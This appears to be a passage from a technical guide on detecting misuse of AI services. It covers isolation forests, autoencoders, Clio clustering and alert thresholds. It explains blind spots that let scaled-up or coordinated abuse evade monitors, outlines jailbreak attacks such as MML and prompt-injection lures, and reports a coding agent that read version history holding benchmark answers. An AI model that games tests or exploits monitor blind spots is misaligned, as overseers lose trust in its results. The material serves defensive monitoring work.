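Suppose five accounts send 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 thousand requests. The first cut falls somewhere between 1 and 20, and the gap below the largest account covers 16 of those 19 units, so the first cut has an 84% chance of isolating that account. By the formula, its expected path length is 1.17 cuts, compared with 3.44 for the account with 3 thousand requests.

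The method then converts the mean path length over all the trees into a score between 0 and 1. Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner (2018), in *Extended Isolation Forest*, give the formulas:

```
s(x, n)  =  2^(−E[h(x)] / c(n))
c(n)     =  2·H(n−1) − 2(n−1)/n
H(i)     =  1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i   ≈   ln(i) + 0.5772
```

Here *E[h(x)]* is the mean path length, and *c(n)* is the average length of a failed search in a binary tree of *n* items. Dividing by *c(n)* puts path lengths from forests built with different sample sizes on the same scale. For samples of 256, *c* is 2 × 6.12 − 1.99, or about 10.25.

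Lecture slides from the University of Bucharest reproduce an example from the 2008 paper in which 4 cuts isolated an outlying point and 12 isolated an ordinary one. If those were mean path lengths in a forest with samples of 256 points, the scores would be 2^(−4/10.25) = 0.76 and 2^(−12/10.25) = 0.44. A mean path length of 10.25 gives 0.5. The account in the table, which is extreme in several features, might well score near 0.76, but that would not mean a 76% chance of abuse.

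An isolation forest is a sensible first detector to build because it needs no labels and, as Liu, Ting and Zhou showed, its running time grows linearly with the amount of data. It also doesn't need standardised features, since each cut falls at a random point within one feature's range, whatever the units.

### What random cuts miss

An isolation forest is less sensitive to how large a value is than the five-account example suggests. If the builder fits the forest only to the four smaller accounts, as one would with a benign-only detector, every cut lies between 1 thousand and 4 thousand requests. An account with 20 thousand requests, or even 20 million, then follows the same branches as the account with 4 thousand and gets the same path length, 1.83.

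Fitting the forest to all traffic doesn't fully solve this. If a provider has 100,000 accounts and each tree samples 256, each account has about a 0.26% chance of being in a given tree. A forest of 100 trees would omit a given account roughly three-quarters of the time. An omitted account at the edge would still score high, because such accounts have short paths, but the score could not distinguish the largest honest customer from someone sending a hundred times as much. A fixed limit on volume can make that distinction with almost no extra work.

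Isolation forests also have trouble finding accounts that fall between two normal groups. Suppose that six accounts are active for 1, 3, 4, 16, 17 and 19 hours a day, and a seventh for 10 hours. The seventh is the unusual one, but a tree has to cut on both sides of it to isolate it. Its expected path length is 2.73, while the harmless account at 1 hour has a shorter path of 2.57 and so looks more unusual. A nearest-neighbour detector would rank them correctly, since the average distance to the two closest accounts is 6 hours for the seventh account and 2.5 for the other. Zheng and colleagues found the same weakness in general, but also found that isolation forests adapt to the data with less tuning than nearest-neighbour methods.

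Their theory is more favorable for detecting a lone account at the edge of the data. Such an account has the shortest expected path if the gap beside it is larger than the widest gap between normal accounts times the ratio of that widest gap to the narrowest. This ratio is usually large in real data, so the guarantee covers only extreme cases, but the method can work on smaller gaps too. In *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method*, Pelletier (2024) also proved that the method can detect points that lie apart from the rest of a finite sample.

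Cutting on one feature at a time causes another problem. Suppose normal customers are either chat applications, which send many short requests, or document tools, which send a few long ones. Hariri and colleagues tested a similar arrangement with two clusters of artificial points, centred on (10, 0) and (0, 10). Cuts made to divide one cluster extended across the empty space and crossed the cuts made for the other. This produced two "ghost" clusters, near (0, 0) and (10, 10), where the forest gave low anomaly scores although there was no data. If the first coordinate is the number of requests and the second is their length, an account at (10, 10) sends many long requests. That is a plausible pattern for someone copying a model, and the account would probably pass as normal.

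Cutting at random angles removed the ghosts with no appreciable increase in computing time. Angled cuts also help when features depend on each other, as requests and tokens do, because an account with an odd combination of the two can have an ordinary value for each. *Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* (2026) adds control over how often the cuts line up with each feature. A builder who cared most about topic spread could make the forest isolate accounts with unusual topic spread sooner. But angled cuts combine several features, so the features' units matter and the builder has to standardise the data.

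The missed accounts produce no alert, so the builder has to look for them. Hariri and colleagues found the ghosts by scoring points across the plane and mapping the results, which is easy to do for any two features. The map won't reveal fifty abusive accounts that behave alike, because they form a cluster that makes each one harder to isolate. Grouping accounts by similarity is a better way to find them.

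### Autoencoders and the bottleneck

An autoencoder's encoder compresses the feature vector into a shorter list of numbers, called the bottleneck, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation of the original vector from that list. Because the bottleneck is too small to hold everything, training leads the network to keep the patterns that most accounts share. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, usually the sum or average of the squared differences between the original features and the rebuilt ones.

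Take requests and tokens alone, and suppose that every normal account lies on the line where the two standardised values are equal. A linear autoencoder, which only multiplies and adds, can describe each normal account with one number:

```
encoder:   y  =  (requests + tokens) / 2
decoder:   rebuilt requests  =  y,    rebuilt tokens  =  y
```

| Account (requests, tokens) | Bottleneck value | Rebuilt account | Squared error |
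|---|---|---|---|
| **Normal (1, 1)** | 1 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| **Many short requests (1, −1)** | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 |
| **Enormous volume (10, 10)** | 10 | (10, 10) | 0 |

The autoencoder catches the account whose requests and tokens don't match, even though neither value is extreme. It misses the account at (10, 10), whose error is 0 because a scaled-up copy of normal use fits the pattern exactly. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, (4, 4) represents a hundred times the typical volume, and its error is also 0.

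With all five features, the one-number bottleneck still stores only volume if the other three vary independently. The autoencoder reconstructs the invented account, (2, 2, 4, −1, −2), as (2, 2, 0, 0, 0), with a squared error of 16 + 1 + 4 = 21. Most of that error comes from the hours, some from the topic spread, and none from the 10,000 requests, so the analyst can start by checking the hours and topic spread.

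An autoencoder requires more design choices than an isolation forest. The builder has to choose the number of layers, the width of the bottleneck and the length of training, and standardise the features so that those with large numeric ranges don't dominate the reconstruction error.

### Anomalies that the network rebuilds well

*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that the blind spot above exists in every fully trained linear autoencoder. Such a network keeps the directions in which the training data vary most and discards the others. A point that starts at the rebuilt version of any normal account can move any distance along a kept direction, and the network will still rebuild it exactly.

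Most practical autoencoders are non-linear, but many use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Bouman and Heskes argue that past the edge of the training data, the active units stay active and the rest keep outputting zero, so the network behaves like a linear one. They trained a small ReLU network on 100 points from a single cluster and found a region well outside the data where its reconstruction error was lower than in much of the cluster itself. A network with sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, avoided this. But when the data had two clusters, the sigmoid network had low errors in a band between them.

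The researchers then trained an autoencoder on pictures of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7. They decoded points from an empty part of the bottleneck to make an image that resembled none of the three. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-rebuilt real digit. Any error threshold low enough to flag this image would also have flagged every normal digit. Because the image was artificial, the result doesn't show how often real anomalies go undetected.

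Some of these failures appeared only with certain random starting values or certain digits, and some disappeared after one round of training and returned after the next. A good test result for one trained network is therefore weak evidence about its replacement. Bouman and Heskes advise users to search each trained network for strange inputs with low errors. If the bottleneck is narrow, users can decode a grid of points and check the error of each, but wider bottlenecks require an optimisation method.

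An attacker may not need such a search, because sending far more requests and tokens in their usual proportion already follows the direction that the network in the table stores. As with the isolation forest, a plain limit on volume is a protection that is easy to add.

### When several kinds of use are normal

*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) explains when reconstruction works by comparing the set of points a network can produce with the set of normal points. If the network's set is too large, it rebuilds anomalies too, and if it is too small, the network rebuilds normal data badly and raises false alarms.

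Chat applications and document tools show how this works. Suppose that the former vary only in their number of requests and the latter only in the length of their requests, so that normal accounts lie on two lines that cross at (0, 0). If the network always returns the nearest point it can produce, the error is the distance to that point:

| Account (requests, length) | Network can produce the whole plane | Only the two lines | Only the crossing point |
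|---|---|---|---|
| **Chat application (3, 0)** | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Many long requests (3, 3)** | 0 | 3 | 4.2 |

Only the middle column separates the two accounts correctly. Yamaç and colleagues call the failure in the left column "join blindness", because the plane is the smallest flat space that joins the two lines. They call the failure in the right column "meet preference", because the network keeps only what the lines have in common. A linear network that can rebuild both lines can also rebuild every point in the plane, so the middle column requires a non-linear network. Even with a non-linear network, ordinary training may not produce this result, since nothing penalises the network for rebuilding points that are absent from the training data.

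Their remedy, Dynamic Push and Pull, adds such a penalty. During training, the method disturbs a normal item slightly and asks the network to restore the original:

```
loss  =  d(rebuilt, original)  +  max(0, α·δ − d(rebuilt, disturbed))
```

Here *d* measures distance, *δ* is the size of the disturbance, and *α* sets how far from the disturbed version the result must be. Suppose *α* is 1 and the method moves the chat application from (3, 0) to (3, 2), so *δ* is 2. A network that copies its input returns (3, 2) and has a loss of 2 + 2 = 4, while one that restores (3, 0) has a loss of 0. A second technique, nested carving, freezes the trained autoencoder and trains another on its bottleneck values in the same way.

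The researchers repeated the experiment with the digits 4, 5 and 7 as normal and the other digits as anomalies. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal item, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Bouman and Heskes's network scored 0.866. Widening its bottleneck from two numbers to nine raised this to 0.893, and Push and Pull added only 0.004 more. The full combination, with nested carving and two other training techniques, reached 0.929.

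The gains were much larger when a network trained on sharp photographs had to detect damaged ones. An ordinary autoencoder averaged 0.504, and Push and Pull raised this to 0.929. Training had included artificial blur, which may have helped with blurred pictures, but not rain or underwater scenes. Scores still rose from 0.440 to 0.946 for rain and from 0.295 to 0.967 for underwater scenes. A variational autoencoder, a common variant, reconstructed heavily blurred pictures better than sharp ones. Something similar might happen in API logs if scripted traffic is easier to reconstruct than human traffic.

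On a set of heart-rhythm records, the full method reached an F1 score of 71%, compared with 53% for an isolation forest. For this and the other standard benchmarks, the team tested versions of each network on known anomalies to choose which to keep, so the selection still used labels.

None of these tests used API logs. The method's guarantee also covers only the kinds of disturbance that the builder includes. In the example, a chat application at (30, 0) still lies on a normal line, so the network would flag it only if the disturbances included large increases in volume. To choose the disturbances, the builder needs some idea of what abuse looks like, although less than labelling examples would require.

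### Unseen jailbreaks of vision-language models

An autoencoder can also score a model's internal activity. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that accept both images and text. The researchers first trained a linear probe on each layer, using 100 pairs of safe and unsafe inputs. The unsafe inputs were harmful requests without jailbreaks. The probes' outputs form a vector with one number per layer. The researchers then trained an autoencoder on the vectors from 320 safe inputs and used its reconstruction error as the anomaly score.

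The autoencoder is trained only on benign data, but the system also depends on the supervised probes that feed the autoencoder. Replacing the probe outputs with raw activations reduced detection the most. Replacing the autoencoder with a separate threshold for each layer also reduced detection, with AUROC falling to between 0.857 and 0.875.

The complete system averaged between 0.971 and 0.984 against six kinds of jailbreak on three models, without having trained on any of the jailbreaks. It also gave low scores to harmless questions about art, computer science and mathematics, even though these subjects were far from its training data. This is encouraging, because a system that detected only novelty would have flagged them. The probes had presumably removed most of the differences unrelated to safety.

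The results are weaker at a false-positive rate of 1%, where the system caught an average of 49%, 76% and 72% of attacks on the three models. It caught no MML attacks, although its AUROC against them was between 0.88 and 0.96. An MML attack hides a harmful request in mirrored text and asks the model to reconstruct it from a scrambled list of words. These attacks scored higher than most safe inputs but below the threshold, which only 1% of safe inputs exceed. For example, one harmless request to write code that reproduces a figure scored higher than an MML attack. GradSafe, a competing method that examines the model's gradients, caught every MML attack on one of the three models but almost none of the other attacks on that model.

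Liang and colleagues also tested whether unsafe examples would improve the autoencoder. They added a penalty whenever its error on a plain harmful request was too low, much as Push and Pull does with disturbed items:

| Model | AUROC, safe examples only | AUROC, with unsafe examples |
|---|---|---|
| **LLaVA** | 0.982 | 0.985 |
| **Qwen2.5-VL** | 0.984 | 0.973 |
| **CogVLM** | 0.971 | 0.971 |

Adding unsafe examples did not consistently improve detection. Across all three models, detection of MML improved but detection of another attack, JOOD, became worse. The researchers suggest that a limited set of unsafe examples biases the detector towards some attacks. However, the added examples were plain requests, which the probes had already trained on, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a builder added real jailbreaks.

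Training took 14 seconds once the team had the data, and checking an input took between 0.25 and 0.62 seconds. The method needs the model's activations, so only the model's operator can use it. It also needs new probes and a new autoencoder for each model.

### Logs of multi-agent applications

Some applications divide a job among several AI agents that pass their results to one another. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) used autoencoders to find runs of such applications that had gone wrong because of an attack or the model's own errors. It recorded 35 numbers for each agent, including tokens, errors, durations, failed tool calls and repeated actions, which resemble the features in the account vector above. One autoencoder reconstructed the sequence of these numbers, and another reconstructed embeddings of the agents' text. A third combined the bottleneck values of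 the first two.

The team simulated more than 2,000 harmless runs of each application to provide training data, then tested the detectors on a balanced set of normal and faulty runs. These are the combined detector's results:

| Problem | Faulty runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Web page that lures an agent into following links** | 94% | 6% |
| **Invented facts** | 65% | 12% |
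| **Malicious instructions in the user's prompt** | 84% | 24% |
| **Biased answers** | 65% | 33% |
| **Poisoned database** | 61% | 65% |

The average false-positive rate was 26.7%, which would be far too high for an automatic response on a busy service. The rows differ partly because each problem was tested on a different application. A false-positive rate depends only on harmless runs and the threshold, so it can't show that one type of attack is easier to detect than another.

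In the last row, the detector flagged harmless runs more often than faulty ones. The text autoencoder did better alone, flagging 71% of the poisoned runs and 28% of the harmless ones. Poisoning changed what the agents wrote but had little effect on how long they ran or how many tokens they used, so adding those numbers made detection worse, even though they can be useful for other problems.

The team also added a language model that reviewed the alerts and reduced the false-positive rate by about 60% on average. The autoencoders take an average of 0.057 seconds per decision, compared with 8.4 seconds for the fastest alternative that used a language model. The autoencoders need some labelled failures, because Solomon and colleagues chose each threshold using a validation set in which half the runs were faulty.

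Changing an application can make its detector useless. On a travel-planning application, the detector flagged 25% of harmless runs before any change. Rewording one agent's description raised this only to 27%, but giving the agents a new weather tool raised it to 89%. With the new tool, the detector still flagged every faulty run. Operators would immediately notice so many false alarms, but they could miss an anomaly that the network reconstructs well.

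A model provider would face such changes constantly, because its customers add tools without telling it. This drift would require regular retraining, which took Solomon and colleagues about five minutes on a graphics card or 68 minutes on an ordinary processor. Collecting the training data is likely to be harder, because they could simulate thousands of harmless runs with the new tool, while a provider has to take them from live traffic, which may already contain abuse.

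## Clustering conversations to find coordinated misuse

Clustering is better suited than an isolation forest to finding fifty abusive accounts that behave alike. It groups similar items into clusters, so fifty near-identical conversations may form their own cluster. But it doesn't score how unusual anything is, so a person has to read the clusters and decide which look wrong.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that Anthropic built for this. Anthropic uses Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", to see how people use its models and to look for abuse. The company now calls the system Anthropic Insights, according to its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026).

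### From conversations to a map

Clio works in five steps:

1. **Summarise.** A small model reads each conversation and states the user's request in at most two sentences, leaving out names and other identifying details.
2. **Embed.** An embedding model turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers.
3. **Group.** An algorithm called k-means divides the embeddings into *k* clusters.
4. **Label.** A larger model reads 50 random summaries from a cluster and 50 from just outside it, then writes a name and description that set the cluster apart.
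5. **Arrange.** The larger model groups the clusters into broader categories, and repeats this until the top level is short enough to browse.

In one public conversation, a user asked for a caption for a video about why small businesses should use video marketing. Clio put the conversation in a cluster named "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics". That cluster was part of a category for social media content, within a broader one for digital marketing. Analysts can browse these levels as a tree or view the clusters on a two-dimensional map, coloured by attributes such as language or growth rate.

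Clio groups conversations by the model's answers to the question in step 1, so a question about the topic produces groups by topic. A question about the user's style of prompting is more likely to group together accounts that share a template, whatever they ask about.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, assuming an average of 1,000 tokens per conversation. Summaries accounted for $45 of that, because a model has to read every conversation. Transcripts from AI agents can be far longer. If they averaged 100,000 tokens, reading 100,000 of them would cost about $2,500 at the same prices.

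### What k-means minimises

K-means tries to make each cluster as compact as possible. It minimises the total squared distance between each embedding and the average of its cluster, known as the centroid:

```
J  =  sum over clusters j of  ( sum over items i in cluster j of  ‖x_i − μ_j‖² )
```

Here *x_i* is the embedding of summary *i*, and *μ_j* is the centroid of cluster *j*. The algorithm starts with *k* centroids and assigns each embedding to the nearest one. It then moves each centroid to the average of the embeddings assigned to it and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Different starting centroids can lead to different clusters.

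Because every item counts equally in the total, k-means can lose a small group inside a large one. Suppose that 500 homework summaries lie at 0 on a line, 500 coding summaries lie at 1, and 10 spam summaries lie at 4. With *k* = 2, these are two of the possible groupings:

| Cluster A | Cluster B | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| **Homework** | Coding and spam | 88 |
| **Homework and coding** | Spam | 250 |

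The spam is three times as far from the coding as the coding is from the homework, but k-means still merges it with the coding. The spam would have to lie beyond about 6 to get its own cluster. With *k* = 3, all three groups separate. Real topics are spread out, though, so k-means may use additional clusters to subdivide a large topic before it separates a small one. A very high *k* can also split one campaign into clusters too small to attract attention.

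Anthropic adjusts *k* to the size of the dataset but keeps the values secret. Someone who knew them could work out how much coordinated activity would probably go unnoticed.

Analysts can also make a small group easier to find by removing unrelated traffic first. Before the 2024 US elections, a model picked out conversations about politics or voting, and Clio clustered only those. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic then removed was prohibited campaign work, such as writing campaign material. Analysts using this approach need to know which topic to search, but not what they will find.

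### How well the clusters match known topics

The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations in 15 languages, which a model had written to fit 20 topics. Clio formed its small clusters without seeing the topics. The researchers then gave the model the list of topics and had it assign each cluster to one. This put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing.

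On a similar set covering 18 harmful topics, accuracy fell to 84%. Some of those topics overlapped, and the model's tendency to avoid harmful subjects probably lowered the score further. The 84% figure is still more relevant to a misuse monitor. Neither test is very informative about small campaigns, since the topics averaged about 1,000 conversations each.

Staff also checked real conversations by hand. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate and found that about 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster didn't clearly belong there. Long conversations about several topics caused most of the inaccurate summaries. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) estimates that roughly 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover more than one topic. Clio puts each conversation in only one cluster, so a long coding session that includes a request for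 help with fraud could be grouped with ordinary coding conversations.

### Abuse that shows up only in bulk

Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Plenty of honest website owners ask for keywords, and no conversation on its own broke Anthropic's rules. But investigators concluded that the accounts were working together, which the rules forbid, and removed them. Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats* reports that the network appeared as an "island" on Clio's map, made up of accounts that did almost nothing else.

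In another case, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic doesn't generally ban an account for a single violation of this kind, but it removed these because they were coordinated. Clio also highlighted heavy traffic from several accounts whose owners turned out to be reselling access to Claude. A search for matching text would have missed some of the abuse because of its format, but Clio grouped it by similarity of meaning.

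These cases are good evidence that clustering can find abuse that single-conversation checks miss, but they don't show how often it does. Tamkin and colleagues don't report how many suspicious clusters turned out to be benign or how many known campaigns Clio missed, so readers can't calculate its precision or true-positive rate from their account.

Anthropic has continued to use Clio, which *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) lists among the techniques that helped the company investigate and ban accounts. OpenAI faces the same difficulty with individual requests. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating text or building a website, that may be innocent or abusive depending on the context. OpenAI therefore concentrates on patterns of behaviour, according to a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse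 of how it monitors for misuse*.

Grouping conversations by topic can miss coordinated misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of fake dating apps that used Claude to send about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The operators' instructions read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception. Topic clusters would probably mix these conversations with those of honest companion apps, so an analyst would also need to see which accounts sent the messages, and how many.

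### Comparing one group's behaviour with another's

Analysts can also look for behaviour that is more common in one set of records than in others. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, apply this idea to the actions of AI agents. Their tool summarises and embeds each action and places it on a two-dimensional map. It then estimates how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map, and subtracts the average density of the other groups:

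```
Δ_g(p)  =  f_g(p)  −  average of f(p) over the other groups
```

A positive value at point *p* means that group *g* performs the kind of action at that point more than the other groups do. Routine actions largely cancel out, which makes rarer ones easier to see.

In one test, 79 of a coding agent's 4,006 actions were looking through a project's version history, which contained the correct answers. A reviewer who followed Hodoscope's suggested order would reach one of these after 3 actions on average, compared with 29 in random order. A version that used HDBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm, took 87 actions. Leaving out the summaries raised the figure from 3 to 31, probably because actions then clustered by project rather than by purpose.

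Hodoscope also revealed the same kind of flaw in Commit0, a coding benchmark. After the maintainers fixed it, one model's score fell from 50% to 18.8%. The researchers' language model judge had described a similar lookup as routine, and identified the problem only after they gave it a report of the flaw.

An API provider could compare this month's traffic with last month's, or new accounts with established ones. But the published tests covered only coding agents, and comparing two groups can't reveal abuse that is equally common in both.

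### Auditing a classifier cluster by cluster

Clusters can also show where a supervised classifier goes wrong. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score 500,000 conversations for concern, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely concerning). For each cluster, they compared the average score with the share of conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged.

The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would mean that the two measures rose and fell exactly together. The square of that is 0.50, so concern scores accounted for about half of the variation in flag rates between clusters. The clusters where the two disagreed were the useful ones. A high flag rate with a low concern score suggested false positives, and the reverse suggested missed abuse:

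| Kind of conversation | Likely error | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| **Résumés and job applications** | False positives | They contain personal details, as prohibited attempts to track people do |
| **Security-related programming** | False positives | Questions about security or networking looked harmful |
| **Dungeons & Dragons** | False positives | Players listed their characters' weapons and damage |
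| **Translations of explicit content** | Missed abuse | Classifiers often failed to flag them |
| **Uncensored novels with extreme content** | Missed abuse | Classifiers flagged 60% |
| **Role-play without limits on sensitive themes** | Missed abuse | Classifiers flagged 31% |

One misclassified conversation could be a fluke, but a cluster of similar mistakes gives the builder something to fix. The cluster might show that the classifier needs harmless examples about games. Platformer reported that Anthropic refined its classifiers after the Dungeons & Dragons finding.

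This audit relies on the model's concern scores being correct. They agreed fairly well with human ratings on 200 conversations (rank correlation 0.84), but the audit can't reveal mistakes the model and the classifier share. The false job applicant's cover letter would probably get a low concern score and no flag, so its cluster would show no discrepancy.

Averages can also hide serious cases. If 995 conversations in a cluster score 1 and five score 5, the average is 1.02. The audit is therefore better at finding kinds of content that a classifier handles badly than at finding individual attacks the classifier missed.

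Analysts can use what they find to improve supervised detection. When Zhong and colleagues added descriptions of misbehaviour found with Hodoscope to the instructions for weaker language-model judges, the judges' AUROC rose by up to 6.5 percentage points.

### Why one grave case can disappear

Suppose one person asks for help with a weapon. K-means will usually put that conversation in a larger cluster nearby, perhaps one about chemistry. If the cluster has 1,000 conversations, the labelling model reads 50 of them, so there is a 5% chance that it reads the dangerous one. Even if it does, it is instructed to write a name that reflects most of the cluster. Tamkin and colleagues therefore say that Clio isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, and that it can't prove that a kind of abuse is absent.

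Anthropic uses another method to examine individual accounts more closely. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) describes a model that summarises each of a user's interactions, then combines hundreds of these summaries into a report. A request to click a button on a web page could come from a software tester or from someone running a click farm to defraud advertisers. The report can help to distinguish the two users, and it cites specific interactions for a human reviewer to check.

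The model has a list of known harms and instructions to also flag clearly harmful activity that isn't on the list. In live use, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list didn't cover. Unlike clustering, this approach doesn't require many users to do the same thing.

### Why Anthropic does not ban accounts by cluster

Anthropic takes no automatic action based on clusters alone. If 3% of the conversations in a cluster of 1,000 don't belong there, automatically banning everyone in the cluster could affect about 30 people who did something else. Others might have asked about the same topic for an honest purpose, like the website owner who asks for keywords.

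A second run on the same data also produces different clusters, so a ban could depend partly on chance. Cluster names are unreliable evidence because Clio's instructions slightly favour names that clearly describe harm. Anthropic warns that legal guidance may be named "uncredentialed legal advice", and that a name can sound worse than the typical conversation in the cluster. This bias is acceptable when investigators use the clusters as leads, because they can read the conversations before deciding.

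### Privacy and what investigators can see

When used for general research, Clio protects privacy in four ways. The model that summarizes conversations leaves out private details, and Clio drops clusters with too few accounts or conversations. The model that labels the clusters also omits private details, and another model removes any cluster whose description still contains them. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the original conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions.

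These protections make mistakes harder to find. Anthropic notes that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and that researchers can't check the categories because nobody is allowed to read the underlying conversations.

Minimum cluster sizes also remove small groups, which may include small campaigns. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted fake email addresses and similar strings in synthetic conversations. When cluster descriptions quoted examples, they leaked a planted string in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained one. Masking such strings and publishing only clusters of at least 25 conversations stopped the leaks but reduced the published clusters from 54 to 32. The mask was designed to match the planted strings, so it might work less well on real private details.

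A determined attacker might still get around all of Clio's privacy layers. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio by adding conversations of their own. They extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the synthetic conversations they targeted.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, partly because the company reveals a study's dates only afterwards and the attacker's conversations would have to be selected in a random sample. In an audit, privacy specialists at Imperial College London failed to identify any user from the clusters Anthropic released in 2026. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider outside researchers, or people those researchers know, who might learn a study's design in advance. Their experiment shows that the layers can all fail together, but not how easily an attacker could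 make that happen in the live system.

*Urania* (2025) describes a similar pipeline with differential privacy, a formal guarantee that limits how much any one conversation can affect the published results. This suits public research but is a poor fit for enforcement, where investigators need to trace a result to particular accounts.

Anthropic therefore relaxes the protections for safety investigations. It turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can link results to individual accounts. With the full protections on, Clio might discard a campaign run from only a few accounts, and investigators couldn't tell which accounts to ban. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says that only a small number of staff can see these results.

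Users must trust the company to enforce that limit, and Platformer points out that another company could use similar technology for advertising or surveillance. Anthropic's safety runs also exclude some API accounts, including those of trusted organisations whose agreements prevent Anthropic from retaining their data, so Clio can't find misuse in those accounts.

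## Setting the alert threshold when attacks are rare

Anthropic's investigators can read a suspicious cluster before they ban anyone. Such review is harder with a detector that scores every exchange and raises an alert whenever the score passes a threshold. Nearly all exchanges are harmless, so even a tiny false-positive rate can produce more alerts than a team can read.

### Precision from Bayes' rule

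In the earlier example, 1% of requests were attacks and precision was 48%. Attacks on a large AI service are probably much rarer than that. Bayes' rule shows what happens to precision:

```
precision  =  (π × TPR)  /  (π × TPR  +  (1 − π) × FPR)
```

Here π is the base rate, TPR is the true-positive rate and FPR is the false-positive rate. The numerator is the share of all traffic that is correctly flagged as an attack. The denominator adds the share that is harmless but flagged by mistake.

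Take a hypothetical provider that handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones and has a false-positive rate of 0.05%:

```
true alerts    =  100 × 0.90            =  90
false alerts   =  9,999,900 × 0.0005    ≈  5,000
precision      =  90 / 5,090            ≈  1.8%
```

Reviewers would read about 57 alerts for every real attack. At five minutes each, a day's alerts would occupy 53 people for eight hours.

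A classifier that caught every attack would raise precision only to 2%. To reach 50%, the provider would have to cut false alerts by a factor of about 55, to 90 a day, or a false-positive rate of about 0.0009%.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that an intrusion detector for computer networks is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms. He imagined a small site with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion affecting ten records. With perfect detection and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, precision is 66%. Lowering detection to 70% reduces precision only to 58%, but raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%, even with perfect detection. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, still lists the base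 rate among the main causes of alert fatigue.

Axelsson assumed his base rate, as he acknowledged, and the one in the example above is invented. A real provider can't simply look up its own base rate, because it would need to know about the attacks it missed.

### Pooling evidence by account

The provider could wait for several flags on one account before raising an alert. Suppose that the 10 million exchanges come from 500,000 accounts with 20 exchanges each, and that ten abusive accounts send ten harmful exchanges apiece. If false flags are independent of each other, the chance that an honest account collects at least three in a day is roughly:

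```
(20 × 19 × 18 / 6) × 0.0005³  =  1,140 × 0.000000000125  ≈  1 in 7 million
```

| Flags needed in a day | Honest accounts flagged | Abusive accounts caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 4,976 | 10 | 0.2% |
| **2** | 24 | 10 | 30% |
| **3** | 0.07 | 10 | 99% |

The base rate has barely changed, since 10 accounts in 500,000 is 0.002%. Precision improves because each additional flag multiplies the already small probability of a false alarm by another small probability.

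In practice, false flags are seldom independent. Suppose half of them come from 500 accounts, such as toxicology laboratories, whose ordinary questions trigger the classifier a quarter of the time. The overall false-positive rate is still 0.05%, but about 450 of those accounts now reach three flags a day, and precision drops back to 2%.

Misses can be correlated too. An attacker whose jailbreak gets past the classifier once will probably get past it again, so ten attempts don't give the provider ten independent chances to catch that account. If the 100 harmful exchanges come from 100 different accounts, the three-flag rule catches almost none of them.

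One partial remedy is to count different kinds of evidence. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of ranking alerts on eight sets of security data. Ranking by the severity label of the rule behind each alert gave an average AUROC of 0.72. Counting nearby alerts on the same machine or address gave 0.81, and counting how many different rules had fired there gave 0.87. A faulty script tends to trigger one rule repeatedly, while an attack with several steps triggers several rules. The toxicology laboratory also tends to trigger one rule repeatedly, so a provider might require both a content flag and another signal, such as an abrupt change in volume.

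A weighted mix of five such measures averaged 0.92 on datasets not used to choose the weights. Only one of the eight datasets contained real users' activity, although the method did very well on that one. The best version pooled alerts from before and after the event, so it had to wait for the later ones. Using only the earlier alerts reduced the average to 0.75. The method is therefore better suited to investigating accounts than to blocking an answer in progress.

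### What a published flag rate leaves out

Anthropic's 0.05% figure for production traffic is a flag rate, which mixes correct and mistaken flags:

```
flag rate  =  π × TPR  +  (1 − π) × FPR
```

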